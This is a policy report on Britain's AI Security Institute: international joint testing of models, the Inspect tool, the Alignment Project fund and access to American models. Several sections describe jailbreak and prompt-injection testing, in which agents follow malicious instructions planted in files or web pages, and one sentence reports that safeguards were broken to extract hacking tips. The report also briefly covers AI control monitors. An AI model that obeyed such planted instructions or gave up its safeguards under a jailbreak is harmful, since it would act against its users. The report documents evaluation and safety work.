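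India did not sign the Seoul statement of intent and was not on the member list in July 2026. Its absence is harder to explain, and the founding documents give no reason for it. The members had planned to meet at the summit India hosted in New Delhi in February 2026. A lack of expertise would not be a convincing reason to exclude India, because Kenya and Australia joined before either had clearly said whether it would set up an institute. India may also not have wanted to join.

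CSIS thought that the Network should be open to more countries but warned that a larger group might be slower and find it harder to agree. It suggested that new members should first show that they could contribute. These are fair reasons to keep a technical group small. But a small membership also means that Britain can claim to look after the Network only on behalf of its ten members, not the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration. The Report has a broader mandate, since both China and India have nominees on its advisory panel.

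The guidance is public, so evaluators in China and India can read it, but their governments had no part in agreeing it. China may prefer to develop its own methods. Brookings describes China's ambition to build alternative institutions for governing AI. If China succeeds, the same model could pass one group's tests and fail the other's.

Rebecca Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, has suggested a way to involve more countries without enlarging the Network. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (2026), she calls the Network one of the summits' "most tangible policy innovations" and proposes linking its institutes with the UN Scientific Panel, so that a wider group could help define what evaluators measure. As coordinator, Britain could put this to the members, but it would probably have to persuade the Americans first.

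## Testing AI models jointly with other countries

In a joint testing exercise, institutes in several countries test the same AI models and compare their methods and results. The Network published three such exercises between November 2024 and July 2025. As intended, its members learned more about testing than about the models. If one institute reports that a model is dangerous, the others need to know how much of that result comes from the model and how much from the way the institute ran the test.

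### Why two institutes can score the same model differently

The wording of the prompt is the most obvious reason. A model often does better if the evaluator tells it to reason step by step. It may also do worse in Kiswahili than in English. An AI agent may fail a task it could otherwise manage if one of its tools, such as a program for running code, is missing or broken.

Evaluators also choose the settings the model uses to produce answers. The best known is temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its next word. At zero, it always picks the most likely word. At higher temperatures, it may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next, so the number of attempts also affects the score. Two graders, whether people or AI models, can also disagree about the same answer.

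Even if two institutes do everything in the same way, their scores may differ by chance. Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Two institutes each give a model 100 tasks, and it solves 40% of them at one institute and 50% at the other, a gap of 10 percentage points. If the runs are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.4 × 0.6 / 100 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.07,

or 7 points. The usual 95% margin of error is about twice that, 14 points either way, so the gap may be nothing but luck. The institutes would need about 190 tasks each before a 10-point gap met the usual standard. If both had used the same 100 tasks, the runs would not be independent, because a hard task is hard for both. They should then compare the results task by task, which usually gives a smaller margin of error.

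Using more tasks reduces the effect of chance, but not the effect of using a different prompt or grader. The Network's members had this problem in their first exercise.

### The pilot, November 2024

For the pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open model made by Meta, so that they would have something to discuss at the Network's first meeting in San Francisco. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, they used school maths problems, a reading test that included unanswerable questions, and a multilingual knowledge test. The members suspected that the maths and reading tests were too easy for a modern model, but this didn't matter much because they were studying the testing process.

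On the maths problems, Singapore's first score was 89.9% and the American score was 96.4%, although both institutes had shown the model the same eight worked examples. The three teams shared their code, read the transcripts together and found that their software extracted the model's answers differently and that they had set different limits on the length of its reasoning. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%. Britain's was still slightly lower, at 94.8%, perhaps because it had used different examples.

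The reading test produced a bigger gap, and this time there was no bug to fix. On a scale of 0 to 100 that gives partial credit, the Americans scored the model at 82.7, Singapore at 77.5 and Britain at 73.3. Chance can't explain the gap of more than nine points between the American and British scores, because each had an uncertainty of less than half a point. The Americans told the model to reason step by step and spent time improving their instructions, while the British gave it basic instructions and no examples. Both scores are valid, but the American one is closer to what the model can do when someone works on the instructions, and the British one is closer to what a casual user would get.

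Only the Americans ran the multilingual test, which covered 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili. But the Americans had given it examples of reasoning only in English, which may have exaggerated the difference. The members concluded that they needed help from native speakers, which several of the other institutes could provide.

### Ten languages, February 2025

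*Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025) summarises the members' next exercise. They published it on 10 February 2025, the day the Paris summit opened. Singapore and Japan led the main part of the exercise, which *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes at much greater length.

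The members tested two open models, Mistral Large from the French company Mistral and Gemma 2 from Google. They prepared more than 6,000 translated prompts in nine languages besides English, including French, Japanese, Telugu and Kiswahili. The prompts dealt with privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages and used a third model to grade the answers. People who knew each language then graded them too.

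An answer was acceptable if it was relevant and did not help anyone do harm. By the human ratings, one model averaged 85.1% and the other 73.7%. Vij and colleagues do not say which model got which score. Most languages scored slightly below English, by no more than about 15 points. The safeguards against jailbreaking were the weakest, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one of the models gave an acceptable answer only about half the time. But English was not always the safest language. On privacy, one model scored about 14 points lower in English than in its best other language.

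Checking the grader against human reviewers was more useful than the scores. The two disagreed on more than 5% of the answers in six of the ten languages, and the rate reached 15% in Telugu and 18.9% in Japanese. Usually the model had opened with a warning and then given harmful help. For example, one prompt asked about running a DNA test on a lock of a named man's hair. The model explained what the test would need and advised the user to see a lawyer. The grader accepted the answer because of the warning, but the human reviewer rejected it because it still encouraged the user to go ahead.

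The automated results looked fairly similar across languages until people reviewed the answers. A government that relied on the automated grader alone might have concluded that the safeguards worked about equally well in every language.

Human judgment also caused difficulties. Canada's team translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the answers by the law and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. The team also found that some prompts no longer tested for misuse. Most languages had few reviewers, and the published figures come from a single run. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes warned readers not to treat the results as evidence that any system was safe or ready for release.

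Britain led a smaller part of the exercise, on cybersecurity. AISI tested Mistral Large on Cybench, a public set of 40 puzzles from computer security contests, and on a test that the French institute had built for its own use. Japan and South Korea translated the material. Because of the trouble with the pilot, the members agreed on their prompts beforehand, which saved time when comparing results. Their summary contains no scores for this part.

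### Agents, July 2025

The last of the three exercises dealt with AI agents. Nine members took part, but the United States did not. The members published their findings on 17 July to accompany the Vancouver meeting, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain again led those on cybersecurity.

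The first part of *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers tests of two models, a large closed one and a smaller open one, on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks told the agent outright to do something harmful. Others made an innocent request, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a malicious instruction. There were also tasks in which a careless agent could do damage by accident, for example by posting a list of tweets when one contained a password. The tools were simulated, so nobody could be harmed.

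The closed model passed about 46% of the tasks on average, and the open model passed about 23%. In the language exercise, the best results for a single category had reached about 99%. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes the drop as a tentative sign that agents are harder to make safe than chatbots.

That may be right, but the pass rate measures competence as well as safety. An agent also failed an innocent task if it refused or couldn't work the tools, and in English about 30% of the innocent tasks failed because the agent couldn't carry them out. Canada's team saw the opposite effect in Farsi. When the user's request was innocent, both agents passed more often in Farsi than in English, even when someone had planted a malicious instruction. The team thought this was because the agents were worse at following the planted instructions in Farsi, not because they were more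 careful. It expected them to become less safe in Farsi as they became more capable.

The gaps between languages are also uncertain. The closed model passed 57.1% of the tasks in English and 47.4% in Farsi, a gap of 9.7 points, almost the same as in the invented example. With 156 tasks in each language, the standard error of the difference is about 5.6 points if the runs are independent, so the gap falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Seah and colleagues were sensibly cautious, noting that a difference of two percentage points amounted to about three tasks.

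There is now better evidence that language affects how well agents perform. Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026) tested seven agents in ten languages other than English in *OmnilingualGAIA2*, giving them three attempts at each task. The agents scored between 8.8 and 18.4 points lower than in English, and larger models did not close the gap. The researchers, who work for Meta, measured ability, so their results don't settle which languages agents are safer in.

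Automatic grading was less reliable for agents than it had been for chatbots. The two grading models disagreed with the human reviewers on about 23% and 28% of cases, most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The models were usually too lenient. For example, they classified a request to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one as innocent. They had to classify each task as malicious or not, although the evaluators already knew the answer. To improve the grading, France's institute wrote a prompt that left out this question.

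In the cybersecurity part, AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two open models on Cybench and on an easier set of 79 tasks. They gave each model ten attempts at every task and then changed one setting at a time. The choice of test mattered most, while rewording the instructions or taking away a tool made no significant difference. On the easier set, one model had mixed results on 49% of the tasks and the other on 57%, so a single attempt at any of those tasks could have ended in success or failure. Scores became steadier with more attempts, up to about five, but hardly any steadier after that.

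The evaluators also found faults in their own test setup. Signs of these faults, such as missing files and failed connections, appeared in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. In one task the instructions gave the wrong file name, which alone caused four failures out of ten. A more capable model might have worked around these problems, but an evaluator who never read the transcripts would have attributed all of these failures to the model.

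In their detailed analysis, Seah and colleagues show that higher temperatures hurt the performance of the model they call E and barely affected the one they call F. Their list of key findings and UK AISI's online summary mistakenly swap the two models. The mistake does little practical harm, because the models are anonymous and the advice to tune the settings for each model is the same either way.

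### Who led and who ran the models

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, went through the published records of all three exercises and noted what each institute had done. This is their count:

| Institute | Exercises it helped to lead | Exercises in which it ran models |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 |
| United States | 1 | 1 |
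| Japan | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 0 | 2 |
| France | 0 | 1 |
| South Korea | 0 | 1 |
| EU AI Office | 0 | 1 |
| Canada | 0 | 0 |
| Kenya | 0 | 0 |

Singapore probably did more of the shared work than Britain, although the two look equal here. Singapore ran the main tests on safeguards in both later exercises, wrote the guides for the human reviewers and led the analysis. Britain was one of three leaders in the pilot and afterwards led only the parts on cybersecurity. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists Japan as a third leader of the exercise on agents, but Seah and colleagues list only Singapore and Britain.

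Adan and colleagues focus more on the countries with the smallest roles. Kenya's institute wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the exercise on agents, and its staff helped write the final report. But Singapore ran those tasks on its own system, and the scoring followed Singapore's rules. Adan and colleagues think that contributing tasks and translations in this way doesn't give a country the ability to test models itself. They recommend that every participant have direct access to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise. They also note that the graders did badly in Telugu and Hindi, and that the Network had no Indian member who could have spotted the problem.

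Canada is rich and did not run any models either, so money can't be the whole explanation. The published reports may also cover the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's, and Canada and Kenya may have been happy with their roles. Still, the criticism bears directly on Britain's claim to be a steward. If Britain looks after joint testing on behalf of other countries, they should be able to carry on without it. Singapore clearly could, and Australia, Japan, France and South Korea have each run tests of their own, but judging by the published record, Kenya could not.

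Adan and colleagues found no further exercise by October 2026. New versions of the long reports on the two later exercises came out in January 2026 under the Network's new name, but they describe tests from 2025. UK AISI's account of the July 2026 meeting in Seoul does not mention another exercise either.

All three exercises therefore took place before Britain became Network Coordinator. After three rounds on testing methods, it made sense for the members to stop and write down what they had learned. But AI agents have changed a great deal since mid-2025, and the Network has published no joint results on the agents people use now.

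### Joint tests with the United States in late 2024

While the pilot was under way, the British and American institutes were also testing unreleased models together. They began with an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes the work as a joint evaluation. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) puts "joint" in inverted commas because the two had run "separate but complementary tests". The subjects tested included biology, cybersecurity and software development. The institutes published their results on 19 November, four weeks after the model's release.

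US AISI and UK AISI next tested OpenAI's o1 before it went on sale on 5 December, and their *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* covers those tests. Both developers confirmed that the institutes had been involved. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* presents the tests of Anthropic's model as part of the company's work with outside experts. OpenAI mentioned the o1 tests in its safety report on the model but left out the results.

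The pilot had just given a good reason for two governments to test the same model. On one reading test, the two institutes' scores for Llama had differed by more than nine points. If only one institute had tested it, nobody would have known how much the result depended on the prompt.

In *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty*, Hersey (2024) already questioned that November whether the cooperation would last. Britain seemed to be moving away from the idea of forcing developers to submit their models, and the future of the American institute was uncertain.

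It is unclear whether the British and American institutes have published another joint test since the one on o1. In the Network's February 2025 exercise, the Americans only advised on the cybersecurity results, and they did not take part in the July exercise. Some technical cooperation survived, since the British-led part of the July exercise used the American institute's version of Cybench. AISI was still testing American models in 2026, but it could do that without the American institute.

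### Inspect

AISI develops Inspect, a free program that runs tests on AI models. It released the code shortly before the Seoul summit in May 2024, according to UK AISI's *Fourth progress report*. An evaluator supplies a set of tasks, a procedure for the model to follow and a way of scoring the answers. Inspect gives the model the tasks, lets it use tools if the test requires them, and logs what the model does. The evaluator can then run the test on another company's model without rewriting it.

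Sharing a test as code in Inspect removes several of the causes of disagreement found in the pilot, because the code includes the prompt, temperature, length limits and scoring rule. If the scores still differ, the two institutes can compare their logs line by line. Inspect can't detect poor questions or a grader's misreading of an answer in Telugu.

The Network used Inspect in the pilot, and AISI used it for the cybersecurity tests in February 2025. For the July 2025 tests, AISI suggested code to convert the two models' output into Inspect's standard form. The EU's AI Office and Australia also ran those tests, so they presumably used Inspect too. The Network's 2026 guidance recommends Inspect to evaluators outside government. There is no full list of Inspect's users because anyone can download it.

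Software like Inspect may spread British influence further than meetings do, and Britain does not need a summit or an official title to provide it. When the Network's members agree on a principle, each institute still has to decide what to do about it. Evaluators who use Inspect apply AISI's ideas about what to record and how to define an attempt every time they run a test, whether or not their government belongs to the Network. Once they have written many tests for it, they have a good reason not to switch.

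Singapore has the same kind of influence through its own testing software, Moonshot. The main tests on languages, fraud and leaks all ran on it, so most of the Network's published results on safeguards were produced with Singaporean software.

AISI has published Inspect's code, so other institutes can copy it and change what they dislike, which makes it hard for AISI to use the program to control anyone. If a British government stopped paying for Inspect, the other institutes could maintain it themselves, but they have no such fallback for the Network's coordination.

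### Effects on developers and governments

Vij and colleagues suggested that developers train and test their models on material originally written in other languages, alongside the usual English tests. They also alerted developers to answers that begin with a warning and then help the user do harm. It is hard to identify a developer that changed a model or a government that changed a rule as a result. Caciolai and colleagues argued in August 2026 that tests of agents in several languages should become standard, but they may well have reached that view without the Network's help.

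The members' discretion makes a response less likely. They named the two models in the language exercise but didn't say which did worse, and they didn't name the models in the agent exercise. That probably made it easier for ten governments to work together, since some have their own AI companies to protect. It also meant that no developer had to explain a bad score in public, and that a ministry choosing a chatbot couldn't find out how the one it was considering had performed.

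The institutes themselves have made the most use of the results. After the language exercise, they used two models instead of one to grade agents, and they stopped showing human reviewers the grader's verdict beside the answer, in case it influenced the reviewers. The point the members agreed on in February 2026 about testing in different languages and cultures also fits their findings from a year earlier.

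## Paying for alignment research through an international fund

AISI can find dangerous behaviour by testing a model, but testing doesn't give the developer a reliable way to build a safer one. In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, an international fund for researchers working on that problem. By February 2026 the fund had grown from £15 million to £27 million and was backing 60 projects. The government promised a second round for that summer, but by August AISI thought a similar programme was unlikely in 2026.

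### Why a government would pay

The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* lists two aims for the fund. The first, AI control, is to find ways to stop a system from doing harm even when it attempts to. For example, a developer might have a second model check every command an AI agent issues and block the dangerous ones. The second, alignment in the narrower sense, is to find ways to design systems that wouldn't attempt harm in the first place.

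Companies have good reasons to do some of this work themselves, since customers won't buy an agent that ignores instructions. They have less reason to pay for basic theory, which competitors can use for free once it is published. OpenAI comes close to conceding this in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, where it argues that AI developers have no special advantage in many kinds of inquiry, and that somebody should explore ideas that would still matter if today's main methods stopped working. The institute says in *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*, a notice to researchers, that it deliberately chose areas it thought the AI safety community underrated. Paying for work that companies were already doing would have achieved much less.

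Ministers have given two different reasons for the fund. When it opened, Kyle talked about protecting the public from the most serious risks of AI, as Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported. By February 2026 Narayan was defending it mainly by arguing that people won't use AI they don't trust. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* also connects progress on alignment with shorter medical scans. Kyle's reason is better. A theorem about incentives proved by an economist at Yale might help to prevent an accident, but few patients will trust a hospital's software more because of it.

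Researchers in any country could apply to the fund, although British taxpayers help to pay for it. American companies make most of the advanced models that people in Britain use, so a safer way of training those models would protect British users equally well whether researchers discovered it at Stanford or in Britain.

### Three of the projects

One grant went to LawZero, Bengio's non-profit, for a system it calls Scientist AI. Language models learn from web pages where facts, opinions and lies look similar, and they can pick up people's bad habits along with their knowledge. LawZero wants its system to track where each piece of information came from and how far to trust it. The system might then learn that a company claims its product is safe, rather than that the product is safe.

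Scientist AI also has two parts that work against each other. One proposes hypotheses and the other checks them, and they communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checking part to have as little agency as possible. It should not pursue goals of its own, so it should have less reason to deceive anyone. The design is attractive, but the researchers will have to show that the sentences people read match what the system computes.

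Another grant funds economics research by Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT. They study mechanism design, which is how to write rules so that people who follow their own interests still produce the result the rule-maker wants. In an auction, for example, the seller doesn't know what each bidder would pay, but can choose rules that make it sensible to bid honestly. In 2005 Bergemann and Morris published work on rules that work even when the designer knows little about the participants. On its page about economic research, the AI Security Institute asks whether similar methods could help when an AI system has abilities its developers did not anticipate.

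Bergemann, Morris and their colleagues are also studying what they call memory design. A developer can erase an AI system's memory, which an employer can't do with an employee. For instance, a developer could ask a system the same question many times and erase its memory after each answer, so that it couldn't keep a false story consistent by recalling what it said before. The economists want to work out when remembering or forgetting would make a system behave better.

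Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford have a grant to study optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model's internal numbers during training to reduce its mistakes. Many settings of those numbers can fit the training data about equally well, but some may produce a model that behaves badly in new situations. Developers find it hard to predict which setting current optimisers will reach.

The Stanford team will test an optimiser called Energy Conserving Descent, whose results should follow a known probability distribution. A developer could then estimate how likely each kind of outcome is and, if the idea works, make the safer ones more likely. But the method still has to be shown to work on models of a meaningful size. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes all three projects.

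This is long-term, theoretical work, and much of it may fail. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes another such project, in which Ben Van Roy will build a general mathematical model of how training could produce a catastrophically misaligned system. None of this work would have helped a minister deal with the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

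### How AISI chose them

The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, in eight countries. Fewer than one in thirteen applications succeeded, though nearly 60% of those shortlisted did.

Applicants first sent a short expression of interest. After checks on their finances and legal status, AISI researchers, known as research sponsors, judged the ideas against five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical usefulness, and the team's ability to deliver. A proposal had to pass on all five. The timetable in the AI Security Institute's *How to apply* left only a week between the deadline and the results of this stage, though there were 800 proposals.

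Each shortlisted applicant then spent about a month improving the full proposal and budget with one of the research sponsors. A separate panel assessed the revised proposals, and a selection board made the final decisions. The sponsors could not sit on the panel, because AISI thought they might favour proposals they had helped to write. Decisions were due in November 2025, but the government announced the awards on 20 February 2026, as the New Delhi summit closed.

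The independent panel is a sensible precaution, but it saw only the shortlist. AISI's staff had already rejected about 700 of the 800 applicants, without giving them individual feedback. AISI's initial screening therefore did most to shape the fund.

Bengio also has a potential conflict of interest, because he sits on the fund's board of expert advisers, who guide its direction and research focus, and his own non-profit, LawZero, received a grant. In *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), the AI Security Institute (AISI) promised to consider conflicts of interest but gave no rules for handling them. Nothing suggests that Bengio had a say in LawZero's application, and a fund that excluded everyone its advisers worked with would struggle to find good alignment researchers. AISI could settle the matter by publishing who took part in each decision.

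### Where the money came from

The fund opened on 30 July 2025 with a little over £15 million. By the following February, new donors had added £12 million.

| Kind of backer | Backers at the launch | Backers that joined by February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| British public bodies | AISI, UK Research and Innovation, Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) | None |
| Public and research bodies abroad | Canadian AI Safety Institute, Canadian Institute for Advanced Research | Australian AI Safety Institute |
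| Philanthropies and investors | Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, Safe AI Fund | AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures, Renaissance Philanthropy |
| Companies | Amazon Web Services, Anthropic | OpenAI, Microsoft |

OpenAI gave $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), which is about a fifth of the whole fund and nearly half of the money that arrived after the launch. AISI's February announcement gives no amount for any other donor, so readers can't tell from it how much Britain or the other governments paid. Canada and Australia, for example, could be paying a large share or almost nothing. This is a poor way to present a fund that depends on public trust.

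The sums are also hard to interpret because the fund offers several kinds of help. Universities and non-profits can get cash for salaries and other costs, and may also get credits to run experiments on a company's computers. For-profit companies may instead receive venture capital in exchange for a share of the business. AISI told applicants that it had a "substantial compute budget" with Amazon Web Services and other providers, but it didn't say how much the credits were worth or whether the headline total included them.

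In February 2026 ministers described the £27 million as "available". By August, the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* reported that the fund had awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects in its first round. If that is right, the average award was about £450,000, within the published range of £50,000 to £1 million, and the first round used up the whole fund. Ministers would then have needed new money for the second round they were promising.

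AISI pays grants monthly in arrears, after researchers report on their progress, and makes advance payments only in exceptional cases. A team of two may be unable to wait for the money, though a large university easily can. AISI also recommended that the projects it paid for directly last four to six months, while those in the fund generally could run for up to two years. Six months is barely enough time to hire a postdoctoral researcher, and too little to develop a new theory of misalignment.

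### Donors whose models AISI tests

OpenAI and Anthropic help pay for a fund run by AISI, which also tests their models. An official who hopes for another donation might be reluctant to publish an embarrassing result. Even if AISI's staff ignored the money, outsiders would have some reason to wonder whether it affected what AISI published.

OpenAI says its grant doesn't influence how the fund selects projects. This is believable for the first round because the company joined after experts had reviewed the proposals, and its money allowed AISI to fund more of those that had already done well. The money also goes to outside researchers, so AISI's testers would not lose their salaries if OpenAI stopped giving.

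But the fund's rules are looser than OpenAI's assurance. They allow each funder to review and score full applications "according to their own criteria". OpenAI joined too late to make much use of this in the first round, but Anthropic had backed the fund from the start. It is unclear whether Anthropic scored any proposals. If it did, it could have favoured work that suited its own products without breaking any rule.

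Researchers may also face limits on what they can publish. AISI told them it would decide on any restrictions case by case, depending partly on who was paying. Researchers own what they invent, but they must give the Alignment Project a free, worldwide licence that it can pass on to others, possibly including the companies. That could help, because a safer training method is useful only if the people who train models adopt it. The restrictions on publication are more worrying, because a company should not be able to withhold research that reflects badly on its models.

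Two of the advisers also had connections to AI developers. Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon was on OpenAI's board when the fund opened, and Sydney Levine worked at Google DeepMind. AISI would have struggled to find seven advisers who understood the subject and had no such connections, but these connections are another reason for it to publish its rules on conflicts of interest.

In Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026), Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, welcomes the research but warns more broadly against depending on large foreign technology companies that might exert "undue influence" over Britain's data. Boost has a commercial interest in this argument because he competes with Amazon and Microsoft for customers. But he is right that credits are less neutral than cash, because they tie a researcher's experiments to the donor's machines.

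On balance, the donations are a smaller problem than AISI's need for access to unreleased models. The companies grant that access voluntarily, and losing it would hurt the institute's main work, whereas losing £5.6 million would hurt the fund. The objection will become more serious if company donations grow. In October 2026 the government announced a national laboratory for AI and biosecurity, for which it would pay £100 million. OpenAI and Anthropic were to contribute up to £200 million in credits for their models, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*.

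### The second round

In its February 2026 announcement, the government said a second round would open that summer. In March, the fund's website still described the round as expected. By August, AISI had changed the notice, without giving a reason, to say it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants.

The most likely explanation is that the people who ran the fund had left or were leaving. In June 2026, researchers from AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus, another alignment research group, set up a non-profit called Sequent, which they soon renamed Resolution. *Resolution (fka Sequent)* lists Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, among the founders and notes that the alignment team had run the fund. A second round would have needed the same kind of people to sort through hundreds of ideas and then work with each shortlisted applicant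 for a month.

The departures fit the timing of the delay, but that doesn't prove they caused it. AISI may have had no money for another round if the first had used up the whole fund. Burnham's government also abolished DSIT, whose online portal applicants had used, in July. Any of these alone could have delayed a round that was supposed to open within weeks.

A general loss of interest in AISI is a less convincing explanation. The government announced an extra £120 million for the institute on 24 October, as The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported, and some of it is meant for research. That was two months after the change on the website, so it doesn't show that AISI had money to spare in August. AISI had not given up on alignment either, since its *Current openings* in October included a job leading alignment work on the risks of AI agents.

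The reversal damages Britain's claim to have kept the work going. Other governments had joined the fund, although nobody at Bletchley had entrusted it to Britain, and Australia's institute joined in the same month that ministers promised a second round. AISI had also told unsuccessful applicants that they could revise their proposals for future rounds, and more than 700 of them might have wanted to. The existing projects can continue, but a single round of grants does little to persuade mathematicians to change fields.

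AISI's other schemes are much smaller. Its Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, had £5 million to award, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* lists awards of £50,000 to £200,000 from the fund, open to academics and non-profits anywhere in the world, for work on problems such as misuse and attacks on a model's safeguards. Through another scheme, now closed to applicants, the institute gave 20 grants of up to £200,000 each for research on protecting hospitals, financial markets and other systems that society relies on.

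Some research on AI control could fit into the Challenge Fund, but a large theoretical project would be hard to fit. ARIA, another possible funder, was taking proposals for its Safeguarded AI programme in September and October 2026, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. That call was for software with machine-checked proofs of security, which is valuable but wouldn't pay for work like Bergemann and Morris's.

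### Whether AISI should be a funder

Cavanaugh and Camilleri had advised AISI against becoming a research funder because the work might overstretch its technical staff. If a research sponsor spent one day a week for four weeks on each of the 101 shortlisted proposals, the work would take about 400 working days, or nearly two years of one person's time. AISI's researchers also had to read the first 800 applications, and they could expect monthly calls with many of the 60 winning teams.

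An institute with over 100 technical staff can manage this work, but it fell mainly on people who understood alignment, and AISI had far fewer of those. The time they spent on someone else's budget left them less time for their own research.

OpenAI argues that AISI was well placed to run the fund because it already had the partners, the process and a large pool of reviewed proposals. OpenAI had just given AISI money, so its praise is to be expected. A better argument is that many applicants came from economics, mathematics or cognitive science and had never worked on AI safety. They needed an expert to tell them which version of their idea would be useful, and an ordinary funding body would have had trouble providing one.

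That argument justifies using AISI's experts, but AISI needn't also handle the contracts and payments. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public funder of research, already backed the project. It could run the fund while AISI chose the subjects and helped to judge the proposals. If several of AISI's researchers then left, the next round might be worse or late, but UKRI could still open it.

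### Other money for alignment research

At its launch the fund was large by the standards of the field. AISI started with £15 million, or about $20 million. Transformer estimated that Open Philanthropy, the biggest philanthropic funder of such work and Transformer's own main funder, had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year. The AI Safety Fund, which the big developers support, gave a little over $5 million to 11 projects in the round that the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes. Britain was already spending more on ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, which had £59 million.

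These figures cover different periods and kinds of work, so they can't support a precise ranking. A comparison with the AI industry needs less precision. DIGIT, a British technology news site, called the £27 million "a rounding error" beside the trillions going into AI development. A fairer comparison would be with the companies' own spending on alignment, but OpenAI, for example, says only that it invests heavily.

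In July 2026, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) promised $160 million to Resolution, a non-profit that AISI's researchers had helped to found a month earlier. In Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026), Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, calls this the funder's biggest grant yet for technical AI safety. About $108 million is firm, and the other $52 million depends on whether Resolution hires well and needs the computing power, according to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. The firm part alone is three times what Britain and all its partners had raised for the Alignment Project.

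Resolution does not replace the fund, however. It wants to employ between 40 and 80 people within two years, and most of its budget will pay for their work and computers, with only a small part for grants to others. A professor who wants to work on alignment while staying at Stanford or Yale may therefore find it harder to get support than in 2025, even though the field has far more money. Resolution also has a single donor for now, and it is not accountable to the governments that had joined Britain's fund.

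## Access to American models, on which Britain's standing depends

OpenAI and Anthropic matter to AISI more as suppliers of models to test than as donors. The institute can examine an unreleased model only if the developer lets it, and during 2026 the American government began to decide what developers could share. In September the White House reportedly asked both companies to withhold new models from British testers. Access seems to have returned by mid-October, though ministers have never said exactly what access Britain had lost.

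### Expertise, access and authority

AISI has the expertise to test advanced models. Its staff have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have examined, according to the New York Times report in The Indian Express, and took only about six hours to get hacking tips out of what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot.

AISI needs access to models, preferably before their public release, and developers decide whether to grant it. AISI has no legal power to demand a model for testing or to stop its release if the tests go badly. IT Pro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* reports that a committee of MPs and peers found that British regulators had no such power either.

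Without early access, AISI's staff would still know how to test a model but would have to wait for its public release. They have no authority to block a release, so a company can go ahead even if they find something alarming.

AISI gets its access through voluntary agreements with the main developers. Under these agreements, according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express, the institute receives models before deployment, assesses their capabilities and risks, and contributes to international safety standards. Such outlines don't make clear how early a company must provide a model, whether AISI gets a version without the usual safeguards, or how much notice a company must give before it stops providing models. The terms may also differ between companies.

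By May 2024, MPs were worried about the institute's access to new models. The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee understood the Bletchley agreement to mean that developers would submit these models to the institute, but Computer Weekly reported that the committee was concerned by a Politico story that the institute had been unable to get some of them. The committee wanted the next government to name any developer that did not submit its models. This would have been a mild sanction, but it would have told the public which models the government had not tested.

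### The Mythos evaluation

The best example of Britain's access to American models came in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic withheld the model from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, and published its findings six days after the announcement.

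That spring the institute also found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network much faster than a skilled human hacker, who would usually need 20 hours. The number of steps matters because a single failure can end an attack. A model that has a 95% chance of getting each step right and can't retry will complete all 32 only about 19% of the time (0.95³²). At 99% per step, it will succeed about 72% of the time. Real attacks allow retries, so these figures are only an illustration of how a modest gain in reliability at each step can greatly increase the chance of completing an attack.

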